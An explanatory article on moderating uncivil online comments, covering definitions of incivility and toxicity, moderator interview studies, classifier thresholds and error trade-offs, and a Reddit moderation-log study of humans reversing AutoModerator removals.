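# AI-assisted moderation of uncivil comments: how moderators judge borderline cases and where automated tools fall short

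## Uncivil comments, moderators and moderation software

Comment moderation means deciding what happens to comments on news articles and social platforms. Large sites receive more comments than their staff can read, so they use software to check each comment as it arrives and then publish it, block it or pass it to a person. The software is often a classifier, a program that scores how likely a comment is to belong to a category such as "toxic". Some newer systems use general-purpose language models, which can be given a site's written rules and asked whether a comment breaks them.

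Much of a moderator's work is easy because spam and death threats seldom need debate. Comments that are nasty without plainly breaking a rule, such as sarcasm, coded insults and harsh attacks on politicians, are harder to judge. Moderators who describe their work to researchers separate these comments from the clear cases. Neither the law nor the site's rules settle how to handle grey-area comments, and two competent moderators may decide differently on the same one.

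### Incivility, intolerance, toxicity and illegal speech

These four terms overlap in everyday use, and a site that confuses them will remove comments it meant to keep. For example, a site might publish an article about a city council's plan to cut bus routes.

Incivility is rude, insulting or disrespectful expression, such as "Nobody costed this plan, because the council is full of idiots." Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, treats incivility as a matter of tone. Removing the rude words leaves the substance, in this case the complaint that nobody costed the plan.

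Intolerance denies people equal standing because of who they are. An example is the comment "With the greatest respect, Muslims should have no say in how this city runs its buses." It contains no rude words, and it would be intolerant in any tone. Rossini treats hate speech as one kind of intolerance.

Rossini tested the distinction between incivility and intolerance on 12,330 comments about Brazilian political news from 2015, some from news sites and some from the Facebook page of Portal UOL, the country's largest news portal. Coders marked 37.8% of the comments as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil in tone, so a filter that looked only for rudeness would have missed almost half of the intolerant comments and mostly caught comments that were rude but not intolerant. Incivility also tended to appear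 where people disagreed and gave reasons for their opinions. The news sites enforced strict rules, so some of the worst comments there had probably been removed before they could be counted.

Many classifiers predict toxicity. Perspective API, Google's scoring service, defines a toxic comment as a rude or disrespectful one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. "Nobody here cares what you think, go and bore someone else" would fit this definition. Because the definition is based on a comment's effect on other readers, it is a poor guide to which rule, if any, the comment breaks. Barnoy (2026) therefore argues in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* that the term is useful only when tied to a specific violation.

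Illegal speech is speech the law forbids, such as a threat of violence: "Councillor, I know where you park, and on Friday I'll break your legs." The other three categories depend on meaning, tone or effect, but this one also depends on place. Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn point out in *Inside content moderation* that a post causing no difficulty in one country may clearly break the law in another. A site's own rules usually also forbid a good deal of legal speech.

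Not everyone draws the boundary of incivility around tone. Bormann (2022), in *Incivility as a Violation of Communication Norms in Public Online Discussions*, starts from the people in the discussion. On the definition she developed with Tranow, Vowe and Ziegele, a comment is uncivil when participants notice that it violates a norm of communication and judge the violation serious enough to deserve a sanction. There are five such norms:

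- Information: contributions should be informative and true. Lies violate this norm.
- Modality: people should express themselves clearly. Sarcasm, irony and ambiguity fall here.
- Process: contributions should connect with one another, so going off topic is a violation.
- Relation: participants should treat each other with respect, which insults fail to do.
- Context: political talk should respect liberal-democratic principles. Discrimination against marginalised groups violates this norm.

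This definition is much broader than Rossini's and includes most of what she calls intolerance. It explains why sarcasm can offend even when every word is polite. The narrower definition is easier to use when writing a site's rules, because a moderator can apply it to a comment before anyone has reacted.

The share of comments counted as uncivil depends on the definition used. Bormann compares three content analyses of online comments. One found that 22% of comments were uncivil, and another found up to 53%. The third counted only stereotyping and threats to democracy or individual rights, and found 3% on Facebook and 6% on websites. The studies also covered different platforms, so definitions explain only part of the difference.

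Researchers also disagree about whether a site should want all incivility gone, so a publisher who removes every rude comment is taking a side, even if unintentionally. Rossini argues that heated language can coexist with real political argument, and that people in power have used standards of civility to discredit protesters and minorities. Bormann, however, cites experiments in which uncivil comments made readers less open to other opinions.

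### Who moderates, and when

Moderators at news publishers are usually paid, though many are not on the publisher's staff. The designer Scott Shigeoka interviewed moderators at publications that used the commenting software Talk, since renamed Coral. Many worked part-time shifts remotely, on contract or for an outside firm. One had instructions to look only for bad words and messages that felt like attacks, and not to read all the comments. Others had been active commenters before becoming moderators and saw the job as building a community. The software vendor may also supply the moderators. OpenWeb, which runs the comment sections of the news portal AOL, trains the paid moderators who make the final decisions there.

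Social platforms outsource this work on a far larger scale. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has relied on thousands of contractors and plans to reduce their role over a few years as it shifts more of the work to software. Stenzel and her co-authors describe how platform companies send much of this work to countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where people review distressing material under precarious conditions.

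Elsewhere, volunteers moderate the comments. On Reddit, which consists of thousands of separate forums, moderators often take part in the threads they moderate. News sites tend to use what Rossini calls "invisible" moderation, where readers see the results but not the moderator. One of Shigeoka's interviewees, at a prominent international outlet, said some commenters thought the moderator was a bot.

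A site can moderate comments before or after publication. Under pre-moderation, no comment appears until someone approves it. Moderators who worked this way told Shigeoka that their employers wanted to avoid risk and liability. This delays publication. Some of these sites have set opening hours for comments, and readers write in to ask where their comments have gone. Moderators short of time approve a few comments under each story so that readers see some activity, and one admitted to stopping after the first few.

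Under post-moderation, comments appear immediately and a moderator reviews them later, perhaps only after a complaint, so readers may see abusive comments in the meantime. Publishers have long been split over whether to moderate before or after publication. *Comment moderation guide offers advice for publishers* summarises an older survey in which 42 publishers moderated after publication, 38 moderated before it, and others combined the two.

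Software has made it easier to combine pre- and post-moderation. A publisher using Coral can switch a single article to pre-moderation. The Washington Post does this for some breaking news, according to the Coral Project, which developed the software. AOL's system handles each comment separately. Some comments get the status "publish and moderate" and go live before a professional moderator checks them, while others wait for approval first.

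### What a moderator can do

Removal gets most of the attention, but moderators have other tools:

| Action | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Publish | The comment appears in the thread, or stays there |
| Hold | The comment waits out of sight for a decision |
| Remove | The comment disappears from the thread |
| Reply | A moderator or journalist answers in the thread, and the comment stays up |
| Ask a question | The site posts a prompt with the thread to steer the discussion |
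| Feature | A good comment also appears under a tab of its own |
| Close the thread | New comments stop, and old ones remain visible |

A moderator can also ban a user or suspend them temporarily. In the older version of Coral that the Coral Project's *The Talk Admin* covers, a banned user's earlier comments stay on the site.

Replying to commenters deserves more attention than it gets. Nieman Lab (2018) reported a survey of readers of 20 American news organisations in which 81% wanted journalists to clarify factual questions in the comments. A reply can also address a harsh comment that would be hard to justify removing because it breaks no rule. But replying takes time, and Shigeoka's interviewees, who often wanted to join the conversation, said they lacked the time.

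### One sarcastic comment, step by step

Suppose a reader comments under the article about buses: "Another triumph from our genius mayor. Could somebody lend him a calculator?" The comment's route through Coral, described below, is based on Coral's *Admin Settings*, but the scores are invented.

The word filter runs first, using two lists that each site writes for itself. It automatically rejects any comment that contains a word on the banned list. A comment with a word on the suspect list still appears, unless the site pre-moderates everything, but it also goes into a queue for a moderator. "Genius" and "calculator" are unlikely to be on either list, so the comment passes. Vuukle, another commenting system, also checks its blocklist before it uses scores.

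If the site has switched on the toxicity filter, Coral then gets a score from Perspective API and treats the comment differently if the score reaches a threshold. The default threshold in an older version was 0.8. Each site can change it, and the setting largely determines how many comments its staff have to read. If the sarcastic comment scores 0.3, it goes live without anyone on the staff having read it.

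A blunter reader writes "our moron of a mayor" in a comment that scores 0.85. Coral warns the reader that the comment may be toxic and offers a chance to change it. If the reader replaces "moron" with "genius" and the score falls below the threshold, Coral publishes the comment, although it is just as contemptuous. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to the Pending queue, where other readers cannot see it.

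Besides holding comments because of their score, Coral can hold a new user's first comments and any comment from a user whose recent comments moderators have often rejected. It may therefore publish one user's comment immediately but hold an identical comment from another user.

The sarcastic version of the comment is now live, and a supporter of the mayor reports it, which puts it in the Reported queue. Coral treats this queue as the most urgent because the comments in it are still on the page, and it shows the newest first. ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement* describes another review tool, Coop, which shows the oldest case first. When moderators fall behind, showing the newest first leaves old cases at the bottom of the queue.

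A moderator now opens the comment and can look up what else its author has written. If the site bans personal attacks, the moderator has to decide whether the joke about the calculator attacks the man or criticises his budget. No earlier step in the process has addressed that question. Bormann notes that irony and sarcasm are hard for both automated analysis and trained human coders to recognise, because doing so depends on context and on what the reader knows. The moderator approves or rejects the comment, and Coral attaches the moderator's name to the decision.

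Commenters may appeal when a comment is rejected. At a publisher, the appeal is often just an email. Some of the moderators in Shigeoka's interviews spend most of their time on such correspondence, sending commenters links to the rules that justify a removal or a ban. Large platforms have formal appeals, but a person does not necessarily handle each one. Meta's examples of decisions in which people would keep a key role were appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, both much more serious matters than whether to remove a joke about a mayor.

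### Three roles for the software

Moderation software can approve or reject comments automatically, sort the queue for human moderators, or recommend a decision to them. A single product may do all three, depending on its settings.

The software decides alone when it rejects a comment for containing a banned word. It also decides alone, less visibly, when a comment scores below the threshold, goes live and attracts no complaint. The sarcastic comment would have been such a case if the mayor's supporter had not reported it. Discussions of automated moderation tend to focus on removal rather than on the decision to publish without review.

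Triage, or sorting the queue, leaves the verdict on difficult comments to a person, but it still affects the outcome because moderators cannot reverse decisions on comments they never see. Barnoy makes this point about systems that automate high-confidence cases and send uncertain ones to people. Such systems help determine which comments reach a moderator and which the site presumes publishable. This limits human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, check and overturn an automated decision.

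An advisory system shows the moderator its assessment next to the comment. Khoros's community software, for example, shows a label with a confidence figure, such as "Acceptable (60%)" or "Spam (90%)", and moderators can open a plain-language explanation. The moderator makes the final decision but sees the system's assessment first, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong.

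### Two kinds of error

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is the removal of a comment that the rules allow. A missed violation, or false negative, is the publication of a comment that the rules forbid. The rules may not settle whether a grey-area comment is allowed, in which case moderators can disagree about whether removing it was wrong.

When it is clear whether a comment should be removed, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, a site might allow insults to politicians, forbid intolerance, and have its software remove every comment that scores above a threshold. The "moron" comment scores 0.85, and the polite comment about Muslims scores, say, 0.3. At a threshold of 0.8, the software removes the permitted insult and leaves the intolerant comment up. Raising the threshold to 0.9 keeps the insult, but also any real abuse that scores between 0.8 and 0.9.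 Lowering it to 0.25 removes the intolerant comment, but also the insult and every other permitted comment that scores above 0.25. No threshold gets both comments right, because the permitted one scores higher than the forbidden one. Real classifiers do better than this on most comments, but as long as the scores of permitted and forbidden comments overlap, moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

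If a site holds suspect comments for review instead of removing them, a comment flagged by mistake is only delayed, provided that a moderator reviews it while people are still reading the thread.

A better classifier can reduce both errors at once by separating the scores more cleanly. Meta claims such a gain. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta told the Guardian its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers when enforcing against violating content, and find 10% more violations. Employees told the same newspaper that the systems often remove posts they should leave alone and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts can be true because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve even if the systems get worse at hard cases.

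Even a site with the best available classifier has to choose whether to risk more wrongful removals or more missed violations. Barnoy, drawing on earlier research, notes that enforcement can differ because people disagree on principle about which error is worse. A publisher worried about liability will accept more wrongful removals, while an editor who wants to keep rough political argument in the comments will accept more missed violations.

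## Interviews with moderators about grey-area comments

Even when a publisher has decided which kind of error it would rather risk, moderators still have to judge individual comments, such as the joke about the mayor and the calculator. Much of what researchers know about how they do this comes from interviews with paid moderators in Austria, Germany and the United States, and with volunteers on the streaming site Twitch. The moderators largely agree about which comments are difficult, but differ a good deal in how they handle them.

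### The Vienna study

The interviews that deal most directly with grey-area comments are those by Stockinger, Schäfer and Lecheler (2023), in *Navigating the gray areas of content moderation*. The three researchers, from the University of Vienna, spoke by video call to 18 moderators from Austria and Germany between June and September 2022. (The article appeared in print in 2025, and some library catalogues list it under Wiesner, Schäfer and Lecheler (2025).)

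The 18 interviewees were social media managers or comment forum managers at news organisations or political parties. The group is mixed, since a party's moderator presumably has to protect the party as well as the discussion, and many of the harshest comments will be about the moderator's own employer. Differences in law probably explain little of the variation between interviewees. Austria and Germany regulate comment sections in similar ways, according to Palloks, who wrote about the study for the university.

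The moderators divided the comments that needed some action into clear cases and grey areas. Clear cases break the law or the community guidelines, and the moderators delete them, sometimes automatically. Grey areas include satire, sarcasm, memes and creative paraphrases of insults. For example, a commenter who knows that a site blocks the word "idiot" might write that a minister "was out of the room when they handed out the brains". In all of these comments, the offence depends on something outside the words, such as a shared joke, a picture's history or the reader's knowledge of who the target is.

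Palloks quotes Stockinger as saying that the majority of comments fall into the grey area. She presumably meant the majority of problematic comments. The study did not sample and sort comments, so even that claim is an impression from 18 conversations. Moderators may also remember ambiguous comments that took a long time to judge better than spam that a filter removed before they saw it. Interviews can show that a kind of comment causes trouble, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is.

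When a comment fell into the grey area, the moderators often relied on intuition. They tried to judge whether it would harm the discussion, taking into account their organisation's values, its audience and their own sensibilities. A moderator can usually recognise a clear case, such as a death threat, from the comment alone, but the harm a joke does depends on who reads it and how they reply. For example, the joke about the mayor might be harmless under a satirical column but start an argument under his obituary.

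This brings the moderators closer to Perspective API's definition of toxicity than to their own written rules, since that definition also depends on a comment's likely effect. But a classifier that scores only the text would give the joke the same score under the column and the obituary, and it has no information about what the site's regular readers will tolerate.

Employers find it harder to defend moderators' own sensibilities as a criterion. Two people can apply the same guidelines and reach different decisions because one is less easily offended. Stockinger said that moderation of the grey area varied significantly between organisations, platforms and individual moderators. Paasch-Colberg and Strippel (2021) found a similar pattern in 20 interviews with comment moderators in Germany. Their interviewees agreed strongly about extreme hate comments, but otherwise differed in what they perceived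 as hateful and how they handled it. The researchers linked these differences to the individual, professional routines and the organisation. Neither set of interviews measured how often two moderators disagree about the same comment, because that requires records of actual decisions.

### How the publisher and the topic change the decision

*The Management of Uncivil and Hateful User Comments in Austrian News Media* (2023) is based on interviews with 36 community managers and three journalists who also moderated. The Austrian outlets hosted comments on their own websites to serve the community and help people form and exchange opinions, but often had commercial reasons for hosting them on social media. In principle, moderators therefore have more reason to keep a rude comment that contains an argument if it appears on the website. Differences between outlets came mainly from the size of their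 moderation teams rather than their values. The same article cites earlier German research in which private outlets found it easier to delete comments than public broadcasters funded by licence fees did.

Even within a single publisher, the topic can also change the decision. *Reporting the Community Beat* (McInnis, Ajmani and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with seven people who moderated discussions at the New York Times. Five belonged to the Community Team, which handles comments across the site, and had six to twelve years' experience there. The other two ran a weekly discussion for school students. A team of roughly 10 to 15 people reviews the newspaper's comments before they are published, and most articles stay open for comment for about 24 hours.

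One of the moderators described a "sticky middle" between comments that are plainly acceptable and those that are plainly abusive. A typical example is a comment that is somewhat troublesome but true, which leaves the moderator wondering whether it is too inflammatory to publish. The interviews include several rulings on political insults:

| Comment | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the Senate majority leader "Moscow Mitch" | Reject | Name-calling |
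| Calls Donald Trump a liar and has something substantive to say | Publish | The comment has substance |
| Calls Donald Trump a liar and says nothing else | Reject | The comment is only abuse |
| Repeats a profanity of Trump's that the newspaper had itself reported | May publish | The profanity is relevant to the story |

The newspaper forbids personal attacks, but "liar" is sometimes acceptable, perhaps because a reader can argue that a politician has lied, whereas "Moscow Mitch" gives other readers nothing to assess. Another moderator judged questionable comments by whether they moved the conversation forward. The joke about the mayor's calculator might pass this test because it suggests that his figures are wrong, or fail because it does not say which ones.

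Moderators also relaxed civility rules when people were arguing about something that mattered to them. One moderator compared a good argument to a boxing match, which should continue as long as people fight by the rules. Moderators gave commenters more leeway on blogs than on news stories because bloggers wanted readers to address them directly.

This approach protects harsh political argument well, but it is less obviously suited to intolerance. One moderator said the team had to publish views it found completely offensive if the commenter followed the guidelines and gave reasons. Rossini found that intolerant comments are often civil in tone. Commenters can also give reasons for intolerant opinions. Whether moderators publish such comments depends on how the guidelines treat intolerance, and the newspaper did not let the researchers see its internal guidelines.

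That refusal also makes it impossible to check the moderators' descriptions against their instructions. The researchers did not compare the interviews with a set of decisions either. Someone who explains a decision to an interviewer will naturally look for a principle behind it, and may have found that principle only after making the decision. This is a particular problem with the Vienna moderators, who said they often went by intuition. The seven interviewees volunteered after the newspaper's community editor forwarded the invitation to the staff, so people who were proud of their work may have been more likely to take part.

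Moderators also use what they know about the commenter. At the New York Times, they came to recognise regulars. One moderator was amused to find an opinionated, "almost grating" commenter posting in the cooking section and seeming like a different person there. This familiarity can help moderators interpret sarcasm, because a regular's earlier comments show what that person usually means. It can also lead them to excuse a regular for something they would not accept from a newcomer.

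Even a polite comment can be hard to judge when moderators are unsure who wrote it or whether the writer is sincere. *Comment Sections as Targets of Dark Participation?* reports on 25 interviews about German newspaper sites, where community managers are expected to separate valid opinions from manipulation such as political trolling. They censor real readers if they are too suspicious and let damaging material through if they are too trusting. New York Times moderators faced a similar problem when readers reported other commenters as paid agents, especially under stories about Russia.

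### Questions, corrections and second opinions

The Vienna moderators deleted comments in clear cases. For grey-area comments, they used interactive techniques (talking to commenters) or motivational ones (encouraging constructive discussion). They often asked a question to learn the context of a comment. When a comment contained a false statement, some moderators tried to correct it and others removed it. Some valued dialogue with users, while others kept their distance.

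A moderator's question can keep the peace and also draw out information missing from the original comment. For example, the moderator could reply to the joke about the mayor by asking which figures look wrong. The commenter might point to the cost of replacement buses, which would add an argument worth keeping to the thread, or respond with abuse, which would give the moderator a clear case.

The two New York Times staff who ran the discussion for school students routinely replied to comments with questions. Each week the students commented on a graph from the newspaper. In a discussion of immigration and crime, some concentrated on the murder figures, ignored the other graphs and concluded that illegal immigrants were causing crime. A moderator asked what conclusions they drew from the other graphs. Another of the moderators' standard replies was to ask students what they saw that made them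 say something, and after a while some students began to ask each other the same question. This is encouraging evidence for asking questions, but the students were taking part in a lesson, and adults who come to a news site to insult a minister may be less receptive.

It is also unclear how common these techniques are. Earlier research reviewed in *The Management of Uncivil and Hateful User Comments in Austrian News Media* found that moderators more often blocked or removed comments without entering the discussion. Interactive moderation was more common at left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. The Vienna moderators may have been unusual, or may have described what they did when they had time, which Shigeoka's interviewees said they lacked.

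Except in a few sections, the New York Times moderators seldom explained their decisions to commenters. One said that doing so would leave her with "a lot of penpals". When they were unsure, they asked each other. Every moderator whom McInnis and colleagues interviewed described posting sticky-middle comments in Slack, a workplace chat program, to ask the rest of the team for an opinion. News and opinion articles had separate channels. If the team needed a ruling, the community manager or an assistant editor joined the discussion and, if the point was important enough, emailed the decision to everyone. The team also met every month to discuss difficult comments so that its members would make similar decisions.

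The answer to a question about one comment could thus become a precedent for the whole team. McInnis and colleagues believe this kept the moderators consistent, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. Shared decisions may still be bad, and a team that talks all day can develop shared blind spots. The arrangement also needs enough people on duty, since a journalist who moderates alone between other tasks has no colleague to ask.

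For *Practicing Moderation*, Cullen and Kairam (2022) interviewed 18 volunteer moderators on Twitch, where viewers chat during live broadcasts. Messages go past quickly, so moderators have to guess at a viewer's intentions and revise their guess as the chat continues. Many used increasingly severe punishments. If a moderator misreads a joke, a mild punishment does less harm than a permanent ban. Those who worked in teams also discussed incidents together and adjusted how they would act next time. News sites can use the same approach to users, but they still have to decide whether the comment itself should stay up.

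### Cleaning and care

Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen's *Re-humanizing the Platform* (2020) contrasts two views of moderation, as cleaning a platform and as caring for it. Cleaning means removing illegal or improper messages. Care is a continuing effort to maintain and improve the platform's culture, including by dealing with forms of mess and disorder that no rule covers.

How a moderator should handle the mayor joke depends on whether the job is cleaning or care. Cleaning requires classifying the joke, which is hard, so the moderator needs a better rule or classifier. A moderator focused on care can leave it unclassified and consider what would improve the thread, which might be a question, a correction or no response. The Vienna moderators mostly used the cleaning approach for clear cases and the care approach for grey ones.

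The appeal of the word "care" makes the drawbacks of this approach easy to overlook. It gives moderators more discretion, which makes their decisions harder for commenters to predict or challenge. A moderator looking after a community may also protect established members at the expense of newcomers, or treat an angry minority as a disturbance, a danger Rossini also saw in standards of civility.

Moderation software creates additional caring work. *Finland* (Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi, 2020) describes Suomi24, a large Finnish forum that received about 31,000 new threads and 315,000 comments a month. Since 2017, the forum had used a model that Utopia Analytics built from human moderators' past removal decisions. The model accepted or rejected each message, but could refer borderline cases and messages unlike anything in its data to a human moderator. The moderators' decisions then became new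 examples for the model.

Soon after the system arrived, messages began to disappear, apparently at random. Some users suspected an attack on free speech, and others blamed a malfunctioning AI. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi think bugs in the forum's own technical system were the more likely cause. The staff explained publicly how people and software divided the work, admitted the false removals and restored messages. Users would have had little reason to trust the moderation without these efforts, although they didn't involve judging whether a comment was uncivil.

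In the Suomi24 arrangement, a model that learns from moderators' decisions can only reproduce judgements they have already made, as Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi point out. If one moderator allows sarcasm about politicians and another removes it, the model learns from both. It may then make a firm prediction about a grey-area comment even though the moderators disagree.

Moderating with care can also be emotionally demanding. *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (King's College London, 2025) describes a study of Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where people write about their experiences of healthcare. Its moderators have to manage their reactions to distressing material while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. Patients' stories are very different from most grey-area comments, but moderators of both face a similar conflict, because becoming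 detached in order to cope may also make them worse at noticing what a person means.

### What moderators want from software

The Vienna moderators wanted better technology, mainly to help with clear-cut problematic comments. Most already used word filters, blocklists or AI tools to find aggressive ones. But they doubted that technology could handle context, and remained sceptical about letting AI decide grey-area cases. Many also saw themselves as spokespeople for their organisation, a role that Palloks says would be difficult for AI to perform authentically.

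However, their preferred division of labour depends on the software recognising which comments are grey, and the joke about the mayor scored too low to be treated as one. The moderators may therefore be right that software struggles with context but too confident that difficult comments will reach them.

Moderators at the New York Times were enthusiastic about Moderator, a tool developed with Google that scores comments for toxicity. One called it by far the most important development because it let the team handle so many more comments. Rajadesingan found in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that the move to AI-assisted moderation coincided with an increase in articles open to comments. Moderators went from judging every comment in turn to rejecting those with high scores and searching for mistakes, such as a relevant profanity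 that the software had scored as toxic or an attack it had missed.

Moderators complained that the software gave scores without reasons. They could see why a comment containing a swear word scored 98% for toxicity, but when a comment with that score contained nothing obviously wrong, one moderator said, you were left "drumming your fingers". Trolls also got past the software by reposting the same comment with one word changed. Investigating a troll took four or five minutes, which moderators could rarely spare.

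In August and September 2021, a German research team asked twelve moderators from public authorities, public service media and similar organisations to try out a prototype dashboard. The moderators worked through a simulated political discussion about equality between men and women while thinking aloud. A classifier marked some comments as potentially toxic, and the moderators could remove a marked comment, reply to its author publicly or reject the recommendation. The team interviewed them afterwards.

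The classifier made many mistakes. Its macro-F1 score was about 65%, where 100% would mean it flagged every toxic comment and no harmless ones. Even so, all twelve interviewees welcomed software that made recommendations, as long as they made the final decision. They may have been more positive than moderators elsewhere would be, because their institutions had volunteered to test the prototype and the researchers belonged to the project developing it.

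The moderators therefore all wanted the power to override the software, but they used it differently. Some lost patience with the recommendations. After seeing three that he thought were wrong, one participant stopped paying attention to the classifier and went back to reading and judging everything himself. Others were fairly satisfied with the same classifier. Different ideas of what is unacceptable could partly explain this, since a moderator who tolerates insults will see more false alarms than one who does not.

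Most of the moderators supplemented the software's recommendation and their own impression by checking whether other users had reported the comment, asking colleagues or consulting their organisation's guidelines. That seems a sensible way to use an unreliable classifier as long as the other sources are sound, but user reports often are not. A New York Times moderator said that some readers reported comments simply for mentioning a bad poll result for a particular candidate. In 2021 Nieman Lab suggested that newsrooms could use a tool for tracking unreliable flaggers.

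All twelve German participants brought up transparency without prompting, but they wanted it for different purposes. Some wanted to compare the software's reasons with their own. Others wanted to get through long comments faster, or to understand the system well enough to correct it. They also wanted reasons they could pass on to the author of a removed comment and to other users who needed to understand the rules. A single explanation is unlikely to serve all these purposes. For example, a list of suspicious words might speed up a decision without adequately explaining to the commenter which rule they broke.

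The researchers showed participants two designs. One highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, and the other let moderators tell the system whether they agreed with it. Five people preferred the highlighting, four preferred giving feedback, and three wanted both or thought each depended on the other.

Highlighting was popular because it saved time, but one participant saw that it did so by narrowing a moderator's view to a few words. He first felt he needed to read the whole comment and understand its context, but admitted that after two minutes he was grateful for the highlighting. Another, who knew more about AI, objected that highlighted words could make the classifier look like a simple word filter. Most participants already believed it was one, although the researchers had told them it used AI. In the comment about the mayor, the software might highlight "genius"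 or "calculator", but neither word explains the insult. Highlighting is most useful for abuse that a moderator could have spotted anyway. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations lead to better decisions.

One participant objected to the feedback design because some moderators immediately delete comments that others consider fine, so the system would receive contradictory feedback. The same difficulty arose at Suomi24. A team could reduce it by discussing difficult comments before using them as training examples, much as the New York Times moderators did in Slack. Other participants objected that giving feedback would add to the workload of moderators who were already short of time.

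The Vienna interviews ended in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the German and New York Times interviews are older still, so the moderators were judging the word filters and classifiers they had at the time. A current language model can process the article, the earlier comments and the site's rules, and write a reason in full sentences. This at least partly addresses the complaints about missing context and unexplained scores, although a fluent reason may still be a bad one. Better software is less likely to change the minds of moderators who see themselves as spokespeople. A newspaper could let a language model answer the reader who mocked the mayor, but many of the Vienna moderators regarded such conversations as their responsibility.

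## Moderation logs: how often moderators disagree and overturn bots

Records of moderators' decisions can partly show how often they disagree about the same comment, which the interviews did not measure. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of these records from 24 subreddits (Reddit forums).

### What counts as a dispute

Reddit keeps a log of what each forum's moderators do. A forum can invite the account publicmodlogs to republish its log publicly. The researchers chose the 24 forums with the most data from those that had done this, and kept only approvals and removals. That left 4,272,178 actions on about 3.7 million comments. People took 55.9% of the actions and bots took the rest. The best-known bot is AutoModerator, a Reddit tool that checks comments against patterns written by each forum's own moderators, much like Coral's banned and suspect lists.

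Alipour and colleagues counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken conflicting actions on it. For example, AutoModerator might remove a comment because of a word in it, one person might approve it, and a second person might remove it again. The researchers call these comments the "gray area". The moderators in Vienna used that term for comments that were hard to judge, but here it covers any comment with conflicting actions in the log, however easy the decision was.

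Disputed comments accounted for 13.54% of the actions. The researchers describe this as one in seven cases, which overstates the share of comments that were disputed. Each disputed comment has at least two actions, while most comments in the log have only one, so the 578,251 disputed actions involved at most about 289,000 comments, or 8% of those in the log. The log also leaves out every comment on which nobody acted.

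### Most disputes involve a bot

The researchers sorted the disputes by who acted first and who acted last:

| First to act | Last to act | Share of disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot | Person | 87.00% |
| Person | Person | 7.79% |
| Bot | Bot | 4.47% |
| Person | Bot | 0.73% |

The same paper reports that 53.86% of disputed cases involved only people and 46.14% involved at least one bot. These figures contradict the table, in which a bot acted first or last in 92% of the disputes.

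The two percentages come from counts of actions (311,465 and 266,786), which add up to the 578,251 disputed actions. For these counts to fit the table, the 8% of disputes without a bot would need to contain more than half of the actions. Moderators would then have approved and removed each of those comments about 28 times on average, which is hard to believe.

The 53.86% is more likely the share of disputed actions taken by people. If every dispute in the table had exactly two steps, people would have taken about 52% of the actions, which is close. In the abstract of the published version, Alipour and colleagues still report that almost half of the disputed cases involved automation, but the true figure is probably above 90%.

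Most of what the study calls the gray area consists of people correcting software. Disputes that began and ended with a person involved at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of those in the log. The top row of the table also includes some disagreements between people, in cases where a bot acted first and two people then took opposite sides.

### "Europoor" and other keyword errors

In one of the corrected comments, which began "fellow europoor here", a user joked about keeping some body fat until spring. "Europoor" is internet slang for a European who is supposedly poorer than an American. The forum's moderators had put the word on a list meant to catch racism, so AutoModerator removed the comment. A human moderator later reversed the removal. The comment counted as disputed because the log then showed opposite actions by two moderators, AutoModerator and the human.

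A moderator who read this comment would see at once that the commenter was making fun of himself. The filter matched a string of letters and could not tell who the target was. An even cruder filter, which enforced a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment about people being "entrenched" in education because the word contains "tren".

Such errors seem to be common. When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95.49% of the time. In 93.46% of the disputes that went from a bot to a person, a person approved the comment right after a bot removed it. Alipour and colleagues call this overmoderation by bots.

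For some moderators, however, a bot's removal followed by a human approval is close to pre-moderation. Forums often set up AutoModerator to catch suspicious comments so that a person can check them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about the queue where these comments wait. Several said they looked at filtered content first, often to quickly restore posts that the software had removed by mistake.

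The study's totals imply that people restored comments after at most about one in eight bot actions. The rest may have been correct, or nobody may have checked them. In political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments containing words such as "idiot", including one whose author wrote of scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed these removals. The analysis therefore counts such a removal as undisputed, although it was as silly as the removal of the "europoor" comment.

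The log is even less informative about missed violations. When a bot misses an abusive comment, it takes no action, so moderators have no decision to reverse. A study of reversals will therefore almost always make filters look too strict, even if they also let many abusive comments through.

### What moderators dispute, and who prevails

Moderators and bots can give a reason for an action, but only about 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had one that the researchers could interpret. They grouped these reasons by type of rule. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputed cases. Brigading means that users of one subreddit arrive together in another to disrupt or manipulate it. Formatting rules, such as a minimum comment length, accounted for almost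 11% of undisputed cases, as one would expect, since a program can check them by counting.

Alipour and colleagues suggest that the disputed categories need more context or interpretation. This is convincing for trolling and brigading, which depend on the commenter's intent. The same question about vaccines may be sincere or a provocation. The explanation is less convincing for hate speech, because the "europoor" removal would also fall into that category. A forum with a bad racism filter will have many "disputes" about hate speech even if its moderators agree completely.

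Bulk decisions also make the totals harder to interpret. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log because moderators had put a whole thread under review. The researchers excluded these comments when they analysed reasons, but not when they calculated the 13.54%. If one moderator removes a thread and another restores it, every comment in it may count as disputed even if nobody disagreed about any individual comment.

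The researchers also used software to group disputed comments by subject, then read examples. One prominent group was complaints about moderators, their rules and Reddit itself. These comments are awkward for moderators to judge, because a rude complaint about an unfair removal may be correct, and the moderator judging it may be its target.

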